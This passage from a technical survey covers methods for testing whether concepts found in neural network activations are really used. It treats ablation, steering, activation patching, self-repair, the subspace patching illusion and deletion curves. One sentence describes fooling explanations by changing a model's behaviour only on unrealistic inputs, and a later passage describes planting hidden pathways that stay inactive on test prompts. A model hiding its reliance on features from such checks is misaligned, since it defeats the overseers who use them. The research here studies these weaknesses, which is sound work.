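Suppose, in the running example, that an autoencoder has missed c2 and reconstructs the activation as 2c1 + 5c3. This gives an output of 4 with or without grass (c3), so comparing against the reconstruction correctly shows that grass contributes nothing. Comparing against the original output of 6 would make grass seem to contribute 2. Subtracting uⱼcⱼ from the original activation also avoids this mistake, because e remains in the activation.

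### Zeroing weights and covering pixels

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, tested Inception-V3 by removing concepts from the image and, separately, from the network's weights. They found candidate directions with a singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. For each class, they ranked the directions by the product of activation and gradient, then used clustering to split directions that mixed unrelated things, such as the top direction for police vans, which also responded to dogs' chests. The concepts were fairly coherent, as 30 people asked to pick the odd image out were right 88% of the time.

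The image test covered the fifth of the picture where a concept was most active. Covering the top concept's region reduced accuracy by at least 80% for nearly 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and covering the regions for the top five concepts did so for 962. However, five such regions could cover the whole picture, so the figure of 962 needs a comparison with random regions.

Graziani and colleagues used the weight test because they also recognised that covered images are unlike normal ones. They zeroed the layer's weights at the positions where the concept vector has its largest components. For the top concept of the lionfish class, they zeroed 204 of 2,048 weights. As a control, they zeroed random weights.

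| | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.920 | 0.762 |
| Top five concepts removed | 0.785 | 0.676 |
| Random weights removed | 0.89 | 0.734 |

Removing the five top-ranked concepts lowered test accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for removing random weights. The concepts therefore seem to matter more than arbitrary weights, but the network kept 89% of its test accuracy without them. As with ACE, the test covers only top-ranked concepts.

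Zeroing weights to remove one concept usually affects others too, because each weight usually serves several concepts. In the running example, c2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) contributes 2 to the output. Zeroing every weight where c2 has a component above 0.5 would remove the first two weights and reduce the output from 6 to 0. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from damage to other concepts. The loss may also be too small if the rest of the network compensates for the removal.

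### Edited activations may be off-distribution

If an edit produces an activation that no real input would produce, the model's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Suppose g in the running example has one more part, which subtracts 10 times the amount by which the first coordinate falls below 1. If the first coordinate is never below 1 on real inputs, this part has no effect on them. But zeroing c1 reduces the coordinate to 0.6, so the new part subtracts 4 and the output is −2 instead of 2. Half of the apparent effect of c1 comes from a part of g that real inputs never activate.

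Activations like this are easy to produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. They also found that three common methods, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, produced activations that differed from natural ones.

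Kumar and Ahuja extend their criticism of image deletion to hidden layers and weights. They mention that someone can attack pixel and feature explanations by changing a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, so that the explanations don't show the model's dependence on an undesirable feature.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations *harmless* if it doesn't affect later computation, just as changing grass doesn't affect the output of g. They call it *pernicious* if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes in behaviour that the test doesn't reveal. To keep edited activations closer to natural ones, they add a penalty when training an intervention. This is a partial remedy. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate, but the penalty applies to harmless departures too.

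In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often pernicious cases occur by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to edited activations. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to tell whether an intervention had succeeded only because of them.

Distance from the natural activations was a poor way to detect interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, these interventions were usually closer to natural activations than those that succeeded legitimately. A better test was to force the later neurons back into their normal ranges and measure how much of the decision disappeared.

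Liu and Chen then applied this test to the unmodified models. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of the successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The figure reached about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, when the search for directions excluded the most obvious ones. However, the test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that worked through planted pathways when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It detected 80% to 94% when these pathways pushed neurons out of range.

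This is fairly reassuring about the edits Liu and Chen tried, which copy values from another input or shift activations towards it. They did not test setting concepts to zero, where the objection seems strongest. The obvious precaution is to use realistic values instead of zero.

### Other components may compensate

Removing a concept can also make it seem less important than it is, because the rest of the network can compensate for the removal. The main evidence for this comes from removing components of language models, especially attention heads, which move information between words.

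McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. They compared the resulting drop in the answer's logit with the layer's *direct effect*, which is the amount its own output adds to that logit. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the earlier one was removed, which they named the Hydra effect. Late layers that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less.

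Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word, but it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

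Perhaps 30% of this happened because these models divide the activation by a number proportional to its length before producing the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the division amplifies everything that remains. This is another reason to be careful with zero ablation, which shortened the activation on every word examined in a head from a small model that showed the effect clearly. Replacing the head's output with its value from another input did so on 91% of the words.

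Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted, and that nothing switches on to repair the damage. In four language models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false judgement. Of 81 other directions that these neurons could influence, 52 acted as *counterweights*, meaning that their contribution to the answer rose in proportion as the main signal weakened. Many of these counterweights reduced support for the answer in the intact model, and weakening the main signal made them reduce it less. Of the other 29 directions, 16 rose and fell with the signal and 13 showed no reliable response.

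Their evidence covers one task and one word of output, so it doesn't rule out other mechanisms elsewhere. Someone testing a concept faces the same practical problem on both accounts.

### Removing concepts jointly

Removing several concepts together can reveal an effect that single removals miss. For two concepts, the *interaction* is

I = (drop without both) − (drop without the first) − (drop without the second).

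In the running example, I = 0 because removing c1 lowers the output by 4, removing c2 lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 6. If g instead caps the output at 4, removing c1 lowers it by 2 and removing c2 doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 4, so I = 2.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help write the correct name, whose logit is normally 2.57 higher than its rival's. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

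Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Even 25 concepts have 300 pairs and more than 33 million subsets. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a set S that someone already suspects is important. They remove each other component u twice, once from the intact model and once after removing S, and score it by

(size of u's effect without S) − (size of u's effect with S present).

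A backup gets a high score because it matters more once S is gone, and an irrelevant component gets about zero. The score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. One could apply the same procedure to discovered concepts, for example by removing the "wavy ocean" concept and testing whether "calm ocean" becomes more important.

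Later layers can also compensate, because they may carry the same concept by another route. The part-of-speech test with LEACE therefore erased the concept at every layer. The procedure works from the first layer to the last and recalculates the edit each time, because erasing a concept from one layer changes the activations in the next. Using the older INLP method on several layers reduced the output to gibberish.

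Joint removal worsens the off-distribution problem, since each additional removal takes the activation further from anything natural. A large joint effect could therefore reflect only the size of the edit. Gong and colleagues checked for this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, in how much their removal hurt task performance, and in how far it moved the output. After these matched sets were removed, the score's AUC for identifying the backups was only 0.40. The backups therefore became important because those particular three heads were missing, rather than because the model was damaged in general.

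## Inserting a concept into a hidden layer

Unlike a removal test, which starts from an input that expresses the concept, an insertion test starts from an input that lacks it or has a different amount of it. The test adds the concept and checks whether the network produces the output that normally goes with it. If it does, the concept was sufficient for that output, given everything else in the activation.

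### Adding, keeping and copying

The simplest insertion is *steering*, which adds the concept's vector v at a chosen strength α:

a′ = a + αv.

In the running example, g multiplies the activation's entries by the weights (2, 1, 0) and adds the results. An image with one unit of c2 and five units of grass (c3) has the activation (0.6, 0.8, 5) and an output of 2. Adding two units of c1 raises the output to 6, but adding more grass doesn't change it. Researchers steer with SAE features in the same way.

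The result depends heavily on how much of the concept is added. If real images contain between 0 and 3 units of c1, adding two units imitates a real image but adding 20 does not, and a large enough change along almost any direction that g is sensitive to will change a prediction. So it makes sense to stay within the normal range and to compare the result with that of adding random directions of the same length.

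Even moderate steering can mislead, because its success shows that the later layers respond to a direction but not that the earlier layers ever produce any activation along it. Suppose the layer has a fourth number that is zero for every real input, and g gives it a weight of 3. Adding 1 to this number raises the output by 3, although the model never uses this direction on real inputs.

A second method keeps only a chosen set S of concepts and drops the rest, much like pasting patches onto a blank image:

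a′ = sum of uⱼcⱼ over the concepts j in S.

As with removal, the reconstruction error e can distort the result. If an autoencoder has missed c2, keeping c1 alone gives an output of 4, but keeping both c1 and e gives the full output of 6, which would make c1 look sufficient.

The third method, copying the concept's value from a second input, also appeared among the removals. Researchers call it an *interchange intervention* or *activation patching*. For a direction v of length 1, the edit is

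a′ = a + (v · aₛ − v · a)v,

where aₛ is the activation for the second input, the *source*. The source determines the strength, so nobody has to choose it.

### One interchange, step by step

Take a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a direction that supposedly carries the landmark's location.

1. Choose a source that differs from the original input, the *base*, in the property of interest, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in".
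2. Run the model on the source and store the activation at the chosen layer and word.
3. Run the model on the base up to the same place, and replace its value along the direction with the source's value.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Compare the output with the outputs for the unedited base and source.

The interchange succeeds if the model now answers "Paris". If it answers "London" or produces gibberish, the edit disturbed the model without transferring the location. This test is stricter than most ablation tests, which count any change in the output.

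Sometimes the correct result differs from both unedited outputs. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and we think a direction holds the sum of the first two. If the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 5 + 6, the unedited outputs are 6 and 15, but the edited model should output 9 + 3 = 12. *Interchange intervention accuracy* generalises this idea. It measures how well the outputs of a hypothesised algorithm and the network agree after matching changes to both (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). Researchers have also used interchanges to test written descriptions of neurons.

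The choice of source determines what the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source would show where the model stores the language, while using "The Louvre is in" would show where it handles the landmark. As with replacement by the average, neither would reveal a concept that has the same value in the source and the original sentence, such as "this is a statement about a place".

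### When insertion and removal disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of copying. *Denoising* copies a value from a normal input into a corrupted one to test whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies a value from the corrupted input into the normal one to test whether the original value was necessary. The two methods can give quite different results.

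The running example shows why. The full activation contains 2c1 + 1c2 + 5c3 and gives an output of 6. Suppose the model answers "yes" when the output exceeds some threshold. Removing c1 from the full activation leaves an output of 2, and removing c2 leaves 4. For insertion, we start with grass alone, which gives 0. Adding the same amount of c1 gives 4, and adding the same amount of c2 gives 2.

| Threshold | Remove c1 | Remove c2 | Insert c1 | Insert c2 |
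|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | no |

With the earlier threshold of 1.5, the model computes "c1 OR c2". Each concept is sufficient but not necessary, so inserting one concept at a time detects both, while removing one at a time detects neither. With a threshold of 5, the model computes "c1 AND c2". Each concept is then necessary but not sufficient, so single removals detect both and single insertions detect neither. The two tests agree only in the middle row, where c1 alone determines the output.

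Both patterns occur in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads, which compensate when another head is removed, to an OR. Their example of an AND is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring only the head does not repair it if "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron does, because its restored value already reflects both words. A late concept can therefore look sufficient even though it depends on several earlier ones.

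An automatic search can miss one input to an AND for the same reason. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores components one at a time. If restoring a component doesn't change the output, the search discards it as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring the first input to an AND doesn't change the output, so the search discards that input. Restoring the second then changes the output, so the search reports only the second. If it tested the inputs in the opposite order, it would report only the other one.

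### Sufficiency, necessity and control on one task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 small, using a name-completion task also called the indirect-object task. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads involved in the task.

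A poor score for a sparse autoencoder is hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether any list of concepts could do better. Makelov and colleagues therefore built a *supervised dictionary* as a reference, using three attributes that they expected the model to use: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, they computed

u(value) = (average activation over sentences with that value) − (average activation over all sentences).

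They then approximated every activation as the overall average plus three of these vectors, one per attribute. They computed the vectors from 20,000 sentences and checked them on another 5,000.

They trained one set of autoencoders on sentences from the task and another on general web text, and compared them with the supervised dictionary.

**Sufficiency and necessity.** To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations a with their reconstructions â and measured the *name margin*, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the average activation plus the error a − â. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with its average. The necessity score is

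1 − |M_average − M_removed| / |M_average − M_normal|,

where each M is a name margin. The normal margin is about 3.3. If the average left 0.3 and removing the reconstruction left 0.9, the score would be 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. The task autoencoders were clearly worse but still useful, and the web-text autoencoders were worse again.

**Control.** To change a name or the order of the names, they subtracted the vector for the old value and added the one for the new value. They compared the result with that of an interchange, which copied the activations from a real sentence with that change. These supervised edits gave the same prediction as the interchange in more than 80% of cases, and each replaced only one vector. For the autoencoders, a search chose which features to remove and add to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the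 real sentence. The search ignored what the features seemed to mean, so the test did not penalise an autoencoder for dividing up the information in an unfamiliar way.

With two, four or six changes, the task autoencoders could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that appears once. The results for the repeated name were mostly unclear, because leaving the activation alone often gave the same prediction as the interchange. The web-text autoencoders often needed 32 or more changes to have a detectable effect. They did about as well as autoencoders trained on the task whose feature directions were fixed at random.

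**Interpretability.** They matched features to descriptions such as "the repeated name is John" and scored each match with F1, which is high only if the feature is active on most of the sentences that fit the description and few others. In the task autoencoders, keeping only the features that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. The web-text autoencoders had many similar features with high scores, but editing with them again took many changes. So features can match a clear description on the task being tested and still give little control over the output.

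The autoencoders also missed concepts that the model used. In one attention head, removing either name's information changed the name margin by about 0.5. The task autoencoders found many features for the name that appears once but few for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the longer vectors, features for the repeated name began to appear.

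The evaluation covers one task in one small model, and the autoencoders were not tuned exhaustively, so the results are weak evidence of how good autoencoders can be. The reference dictionary also depends on knowing the right attributes in advance. An alternative dictionary with separate attributes for the first, second and third name in the sentence approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

### The subspace patching illusion

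An interchange can succeed even if the model does not use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values and then into an output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first hidden value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it *disconnected*. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it *dormant*. Only the third carries x to the output.

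Let the base be x = 1, with h = (1, 0, 1), and the source x = 5, with h = (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now copy along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant directions:

- The base's value along v is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
- Adding 4/√2 times v changes h by (2, 2, 0), to (3, 2, 1).
- The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

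This interchange never changed the third value, even though it appears to succeed perfectly. The inputs differ in the disconnected part of v, and the edit passed half of that difference to the dormant part, setting it to 2, a value no input produces. If we instead copy the first two values in full, h becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. A direction can therefore appear to carry the signal even when the plane containing it carries none.

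Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small using *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the direction to copy by gradient descent. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that maximises interchange accuracy, whereas Makelov and colleagues trained for the desired change in the name margin. They trained one direction to carry the order of the names in an MLP layer, a block that processes each word's activation separately, and another to do so in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every head and MLP adds its output. The MLP reduces its 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later.

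The table gives the fall in the name margin as a percentage of its original value. At 100%, the two names are tied on average.

| Part copied | Fall in the name margin | Share of predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
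| Residual stream: same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and copying the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the original name. In the residual stream, all three edits worked. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which can't reflect anything the layer had learned.

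### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such cases reflect how networks spread information across many values. A layer's activations normally vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part.

They show that removing the disconnected part can make even the third value in the small network look illusory. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shortened vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so it looks less illusory than the good one. If we stretch both shortened vectors back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, both give 5 and pass the test. With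 or without this stretching, the test cannot identify the bad direction in the small network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the small network are artificial, because rotating the three hidden values can make the illusory direction the one that carries x. They argue that this matters less in a real model, where such a rotation would mix the MLP with other components that have different functions.

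Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They treat a flip rate of about 4% as a failure to find anything, because their own direction in the residual stream reached 70%. They object to the name margin as a measure because a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the margin without affecting any prediction. That example starts near a tie, whereas GPT-2's average margin of about 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing that margin by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Several components often contribute to an answer, so a component that shifts the odds this much could matter without flipping many predictions.

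A stronger objection applies to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the model's answers to factual questions. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so, as Wu and colleagues reasonably say, it may have learned only to return the source's answer.

The reply does not explain why a direction in the MLP has a large effect when copying the whole MLP activation does not. The layer may contain two useful signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because their argument predicts such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components when information passes from one to the other without going through the MLP.

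Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this kind of mismatch is common with DAS. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the small network, copying everything raises the output by 4. The direction with the largest effect raises it by

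½(4 + √5 × √32) ≈ 8.3,

where √5 is the length of the output weights and √32 is the length of the difference between the two activations. The output would be 9.3, although the source's own output is only 5. A method that always rewards a larger effect will tend towards this direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying the whole activation at 18,221 places in six small language models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. The training objective explains much of the excess. At the last activation before the output, DAS typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the input, depending on the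 model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, it typically came within 3%.

They don't think their comparison settles whether to call such cases illusions, and it would miss the illusion in the small network, where the illusory direction and the whole activation have the same effect. But on whether the model uses a concept at a given place on normal inputs, the comparison in GPT-2 seems to me to favour Makelov and colleagues. The 46.7% measures what someone can make the MLP do, which is not good evidence that the MLP normally carries the order of the names.

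The risk is lower for concepts found by clustering or PCA, because these methods don't select directions for their effect on the output. In the small network, PCA would find (1, 0, 1)/√2, the only direction in which the activations vary. Copying along it gives (5, 0, 5), the source's activation.

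## Deletion and insertion curves

Removing or inserting one concept gives one number, but most explanations rank many concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues tested such a ranking by deleting patches of an image in order of importance. Fel and colleagues did the same in the hidden layer, using three measures they adapted from tests of pixel explanations.

### C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity

All three measures use the factorised activation a ≈ uVᵀ, where u lists the amount of each concept in one input and V holds the concept vectors.

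*C-Deletion* first records the output of g on the reconstruction uVᵀ. It then sets the concepts' amounts to zero one at a time, starting with the top-ranked concept, and records the output after each step until all are zero. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs. Lower is better, because a good ranking makes the output fall early. *C-Insertion* starts with every amount at zero and restores the concepts in the same order, so higher is better.

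In the running example, c1 contributes 4 to the output, c2 contributes 2 and grass (c3) contributes nothing. Deleting them in that order gives outputs of 6, 2, 0 and 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. Dividing by 18, the area if the output had stayed at 6 throughout, gives 0.28. Ranking the concepts by how strongly the input expresses them would put grass first and give a much worse curve.

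| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2, c3 (by contribution) | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| c3, c1, c2 (by strength of expression) | 6, 6, 2, 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| c3, c2, c1 (reverse of the right order) | 6, 6, 4, 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The two areas add up to 1 in each row because the concepts' contributions add together. When concepts interact, the areas may not add up to 1. If g caps the output at 4, the order c1, c2, c3 gives 4, 2, 0, 0 for deletion and 0, 4, 4, 4 for insertion, with areas of 0.33 and 0.83.

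*C-μFidelity* tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. One removes many random sets S of the same size and calculates the correlation, across these sets, between

the sum of the scores φᵢ of the concepts in S, and the drop g(uVᵀ) − g(u′Vᵀ),

where u′ is u with the amounts in S set to zero. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give a correlation of 1 in the example. Scores of 400, 2 and 0 would produce the same ideal curves, but the correlation falls to 0.87. Using the strength of expression (2, 1 and 5) as the score gives −0.72.

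### Scores that produce the ranking

Most of the scores that Fel and colleagues ranked were first developed to find important pixels. The table shows six of them applied to the running example.

| Score | Calculation | c1, c2, c3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output per unit of the concept | 2, 2, 0 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the amount of the concept | 4, 2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient while all the amounts rise together from zero, times the amount | 4, 2, 0 |
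| Occlusion | Drop in the output when only this concept's amount is zero | 4, 2, 0 |
| RISE | Average output under random masks that leave this concept whole | 5, 4, 3 |
| Total Sobol index | Share of the output's variance that involves this concept | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |

The gradient gives c1 and c2 the same score because it ignores how much of each concept the input contains. TCAV has the same problem. Breaking the tie by putting c2 first raises the deletion area from 0.28 to 0.39.

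The Sobol index comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies how a model's output varies with its inputs. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, a concept discovery method based on NMF, used it as follows:

1. Multiply the amount of each concept by its own random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, and run g on the result to get an output Y.
2. Hold all the random numbers except Mᵢ fixed, and measure how much Y varies as Mᵢ changes.
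3. Average this variance over many settings of the other random numbers, and divide by the total variance of Y:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

When contributions add together, the variance due to each concept is proportional to the square of its contribution. Squaring 4, 2 and 0 gives 16, 4 and 0, so the indices are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. When concepts interact, the variance due to the interaction counts towards every concept involved, so the indices can add up to more than 1. Shapley values also allow for interactions, by averaging a concept's effect over all possible orders of adding the concepts.

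Several of these scores apply to single images, so they can show differences between images that a class-wide ranking does not. Fel and colleagues used integrated gradients and found that peel texture was the top concept in 90% of lemon pictures. In some of the rest, the top concept was a pile of round yellow objects, and the classifier got only 40% of those pictures right.

### Why several scores are optimal at the last layer

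Fel and colleagues prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible result on all three measures if only a linear layer follows. The output is then a constant plus the sum of the concepts' contributions, where concept i contributes

uᵢ × (vᵢ · w),

with vᵢ the concept's vector and w the class's weights.

Among all sets of n concepts, deleting the n with the largest contributions lowers the output the most. The best n + 1 concepts to delete are those n plus the one with the next largest contribution, so a single order is best at every step. Any score that ranks the concepts by contribution is therefore optimal for deletion, and the same argument works for insertion. To be optimal for C-μFidelity, the score must also be an increasing linear function of the contribution, which makes the correlation exactly 1. RISE meets this condition in the example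 because its score is 3 plus half the contribution.

The other scores can fail even when the function is linear. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of u, gives the same tie as the gradient. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients, which is zero for every concept because the gradient of a linear function is constant. The Sobol index fails when a concept lowers the output. A concept that contributes −3 has a higher index than one that contributes 2, so it is deleted first, which raises the output. Whether this is a defect depends on whether "important" should include evidence against the class.

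The theorem shows only that the ranking is optimal for a given set of concepts, which may be poor ones. It also assumes that the curve shows the class's logit rather than its probability. The probability also depends on the other classes, so a concept that supports two classes equally can contribute a lot to the logit and hardly affect the probability.

The proof fails for earlier layers, because the effect of deleting a concept depends on which others remain. Suppose the later layers add 3 to the "ship" output if the picture contains wavy ocean or calm ocean (or both), and add 2 if it contains a hull. A picture with all three concepts has an output of 5. The best single concept to delete is the hull, which lowers the output to 3, whereas deleting either kind of ocean leaves it at 5. But the best pair to delete is the two kinds of ocean, which lowers the output to 2, so no single order is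 best at both steps.

The best order for deletion is also no longer the best for insertion.

| Order | Deletion outputs | Area | Insertion outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, wavy, calm | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 0.57 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 0.63 |
| Wavy, hull, calm | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 0.70 | 0, 3, 5, 5 | 0.70 |
| Wavy, calm, hull | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 0.63 | 0, 3, 3, 5 | 0.57 |

Occlusion gives the hull a score of 2 and both kinds of ocean a score of 0, since each kind of ocean backs up the other. These scores produce the best deletion curve, although they miss the ocean's influence on the output, which is the largest. Sobol indices detect the backup. With masks that switch each concept fully on or off, they are 0.42 for each kind of ocean and 0.37 for the hull. Yet the resulting order (wavy, calm, hull) does worse than occlusion's on both curves. So in a layer with backups, a steeper curve doesn't always mean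 the score describes the model better.

### Sobol indices against TCAV

*CRAFT* compares the Sobol and TCAV rankings on a ResNet50V2 classifier, using 100,000 ImageNet images and five random seeds. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves for both deletion and insertion, whether the concepts came from NMF, PCA or either of two other factorisation methods.

The paper attributes the difference to noise in the gradients, which increases further from the output. TCAV also ignores the size of the gradient and the amount of the concept, so it was fairly easy to beat. The result is good evidence against ranking concepts by TCAV, but weaker evidence for ranking them by Sobol indices, because simple occlusion might have done as well, and at the last layer no ranking can beat it.

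Fel and colleagues later used integrated gradients at the last layer. Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, chose integrated gradients for its results on the three measures and extended it to trace how concepts in one layer of a ResNet50 contribute to concepts in later layers. The theorem doesn't cover that use because the layers in between are not linear.

### Contributions built into the network

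*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) changes the network so that concept importance doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. It places a sparse autoencoder in the middle of an image classifier and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. The classifier is a B-cos network, which has no bias terms and whose layers each multiply their input by a matrix that depends on that input. For a given image, the later layers therefore reduce to a single matrix, and the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions.

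An exact sum doesn't guarantee that deleting a concept lowers the logit by that concept's contribution, because the deletion also changes the matrix. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran C-Deletion on eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. In both a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, ranking concepts by contribution made the logit and the accuracy fall faster than ranking them by gradient or Sobol index. The gap was largest in earlier layers.

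Both rival methods, Sobol indices and the gradient, were at a disadvantage. The dictionaries contained 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and estimating Sobol indices takes more computation as the number of concepts rises. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore used only 4 sets of random masks per image, where *CRAFT* had used 32, and even this took more than 32,000 runs of the network for each image. The gradient can be large for a concept that is absent from the image, and deleting an absent concept does nothing. Because few of the thousands of concepts are active in any image, ranking them by gradient probably wasted many of the early deletions. Gradient × input or occlusion would have been a harder test.

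In an early layer, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small group of concepts that were active on every image. They suspect that these concepts encode the average activation, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. If so, the collapse shows that the later layers need this shared baseline, not that they rely on a few recognisable things. Replacing each of these concepts with its average value would presumably have reduced accuracy much less.

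They then repeated the test without deleting the always-active concepts. The sudden drop disappeared, but ranking by contribution still gave the steepest curves. This second test is better evidence for their scores, because a ranking could do well in the original test just by putting a few always-active concepts first.

### Comparing different sets of concepts

A deletion curve compares ways of ordering one fixed set of concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the same concepts and layer for every score, because differences in the number of concepts or in how influence is distributed among them would otherwise also affect the curves.

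Comparing areas between different sets of concepts can be misleading. In the running example, suppose another method finds the same three concepts plus seven more that the model doesn't use. With the concepts deleted in the right order, the outputs are 6, 2 and then nine zeros, so the deletion area falls from 0.28 to 0.08. The insertion area rises from 0.72 to 0.92. Both areas look much better, although the method has only added unused concepts.

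Merging concepts has a similar effect. If a method returns c1 and c2 as one two-dimensional concept, the first deletion takes the output from 6 to 0 and the area is 0.25. Plotting the output against the number of dimensions removed corrects for this. The merged concept then scores 0.33, which is worse than the score for deleting c1 and c2 separately. Vielhaben and colleagues similarly counted pixels instead of concepts when they deleted parts of an image.

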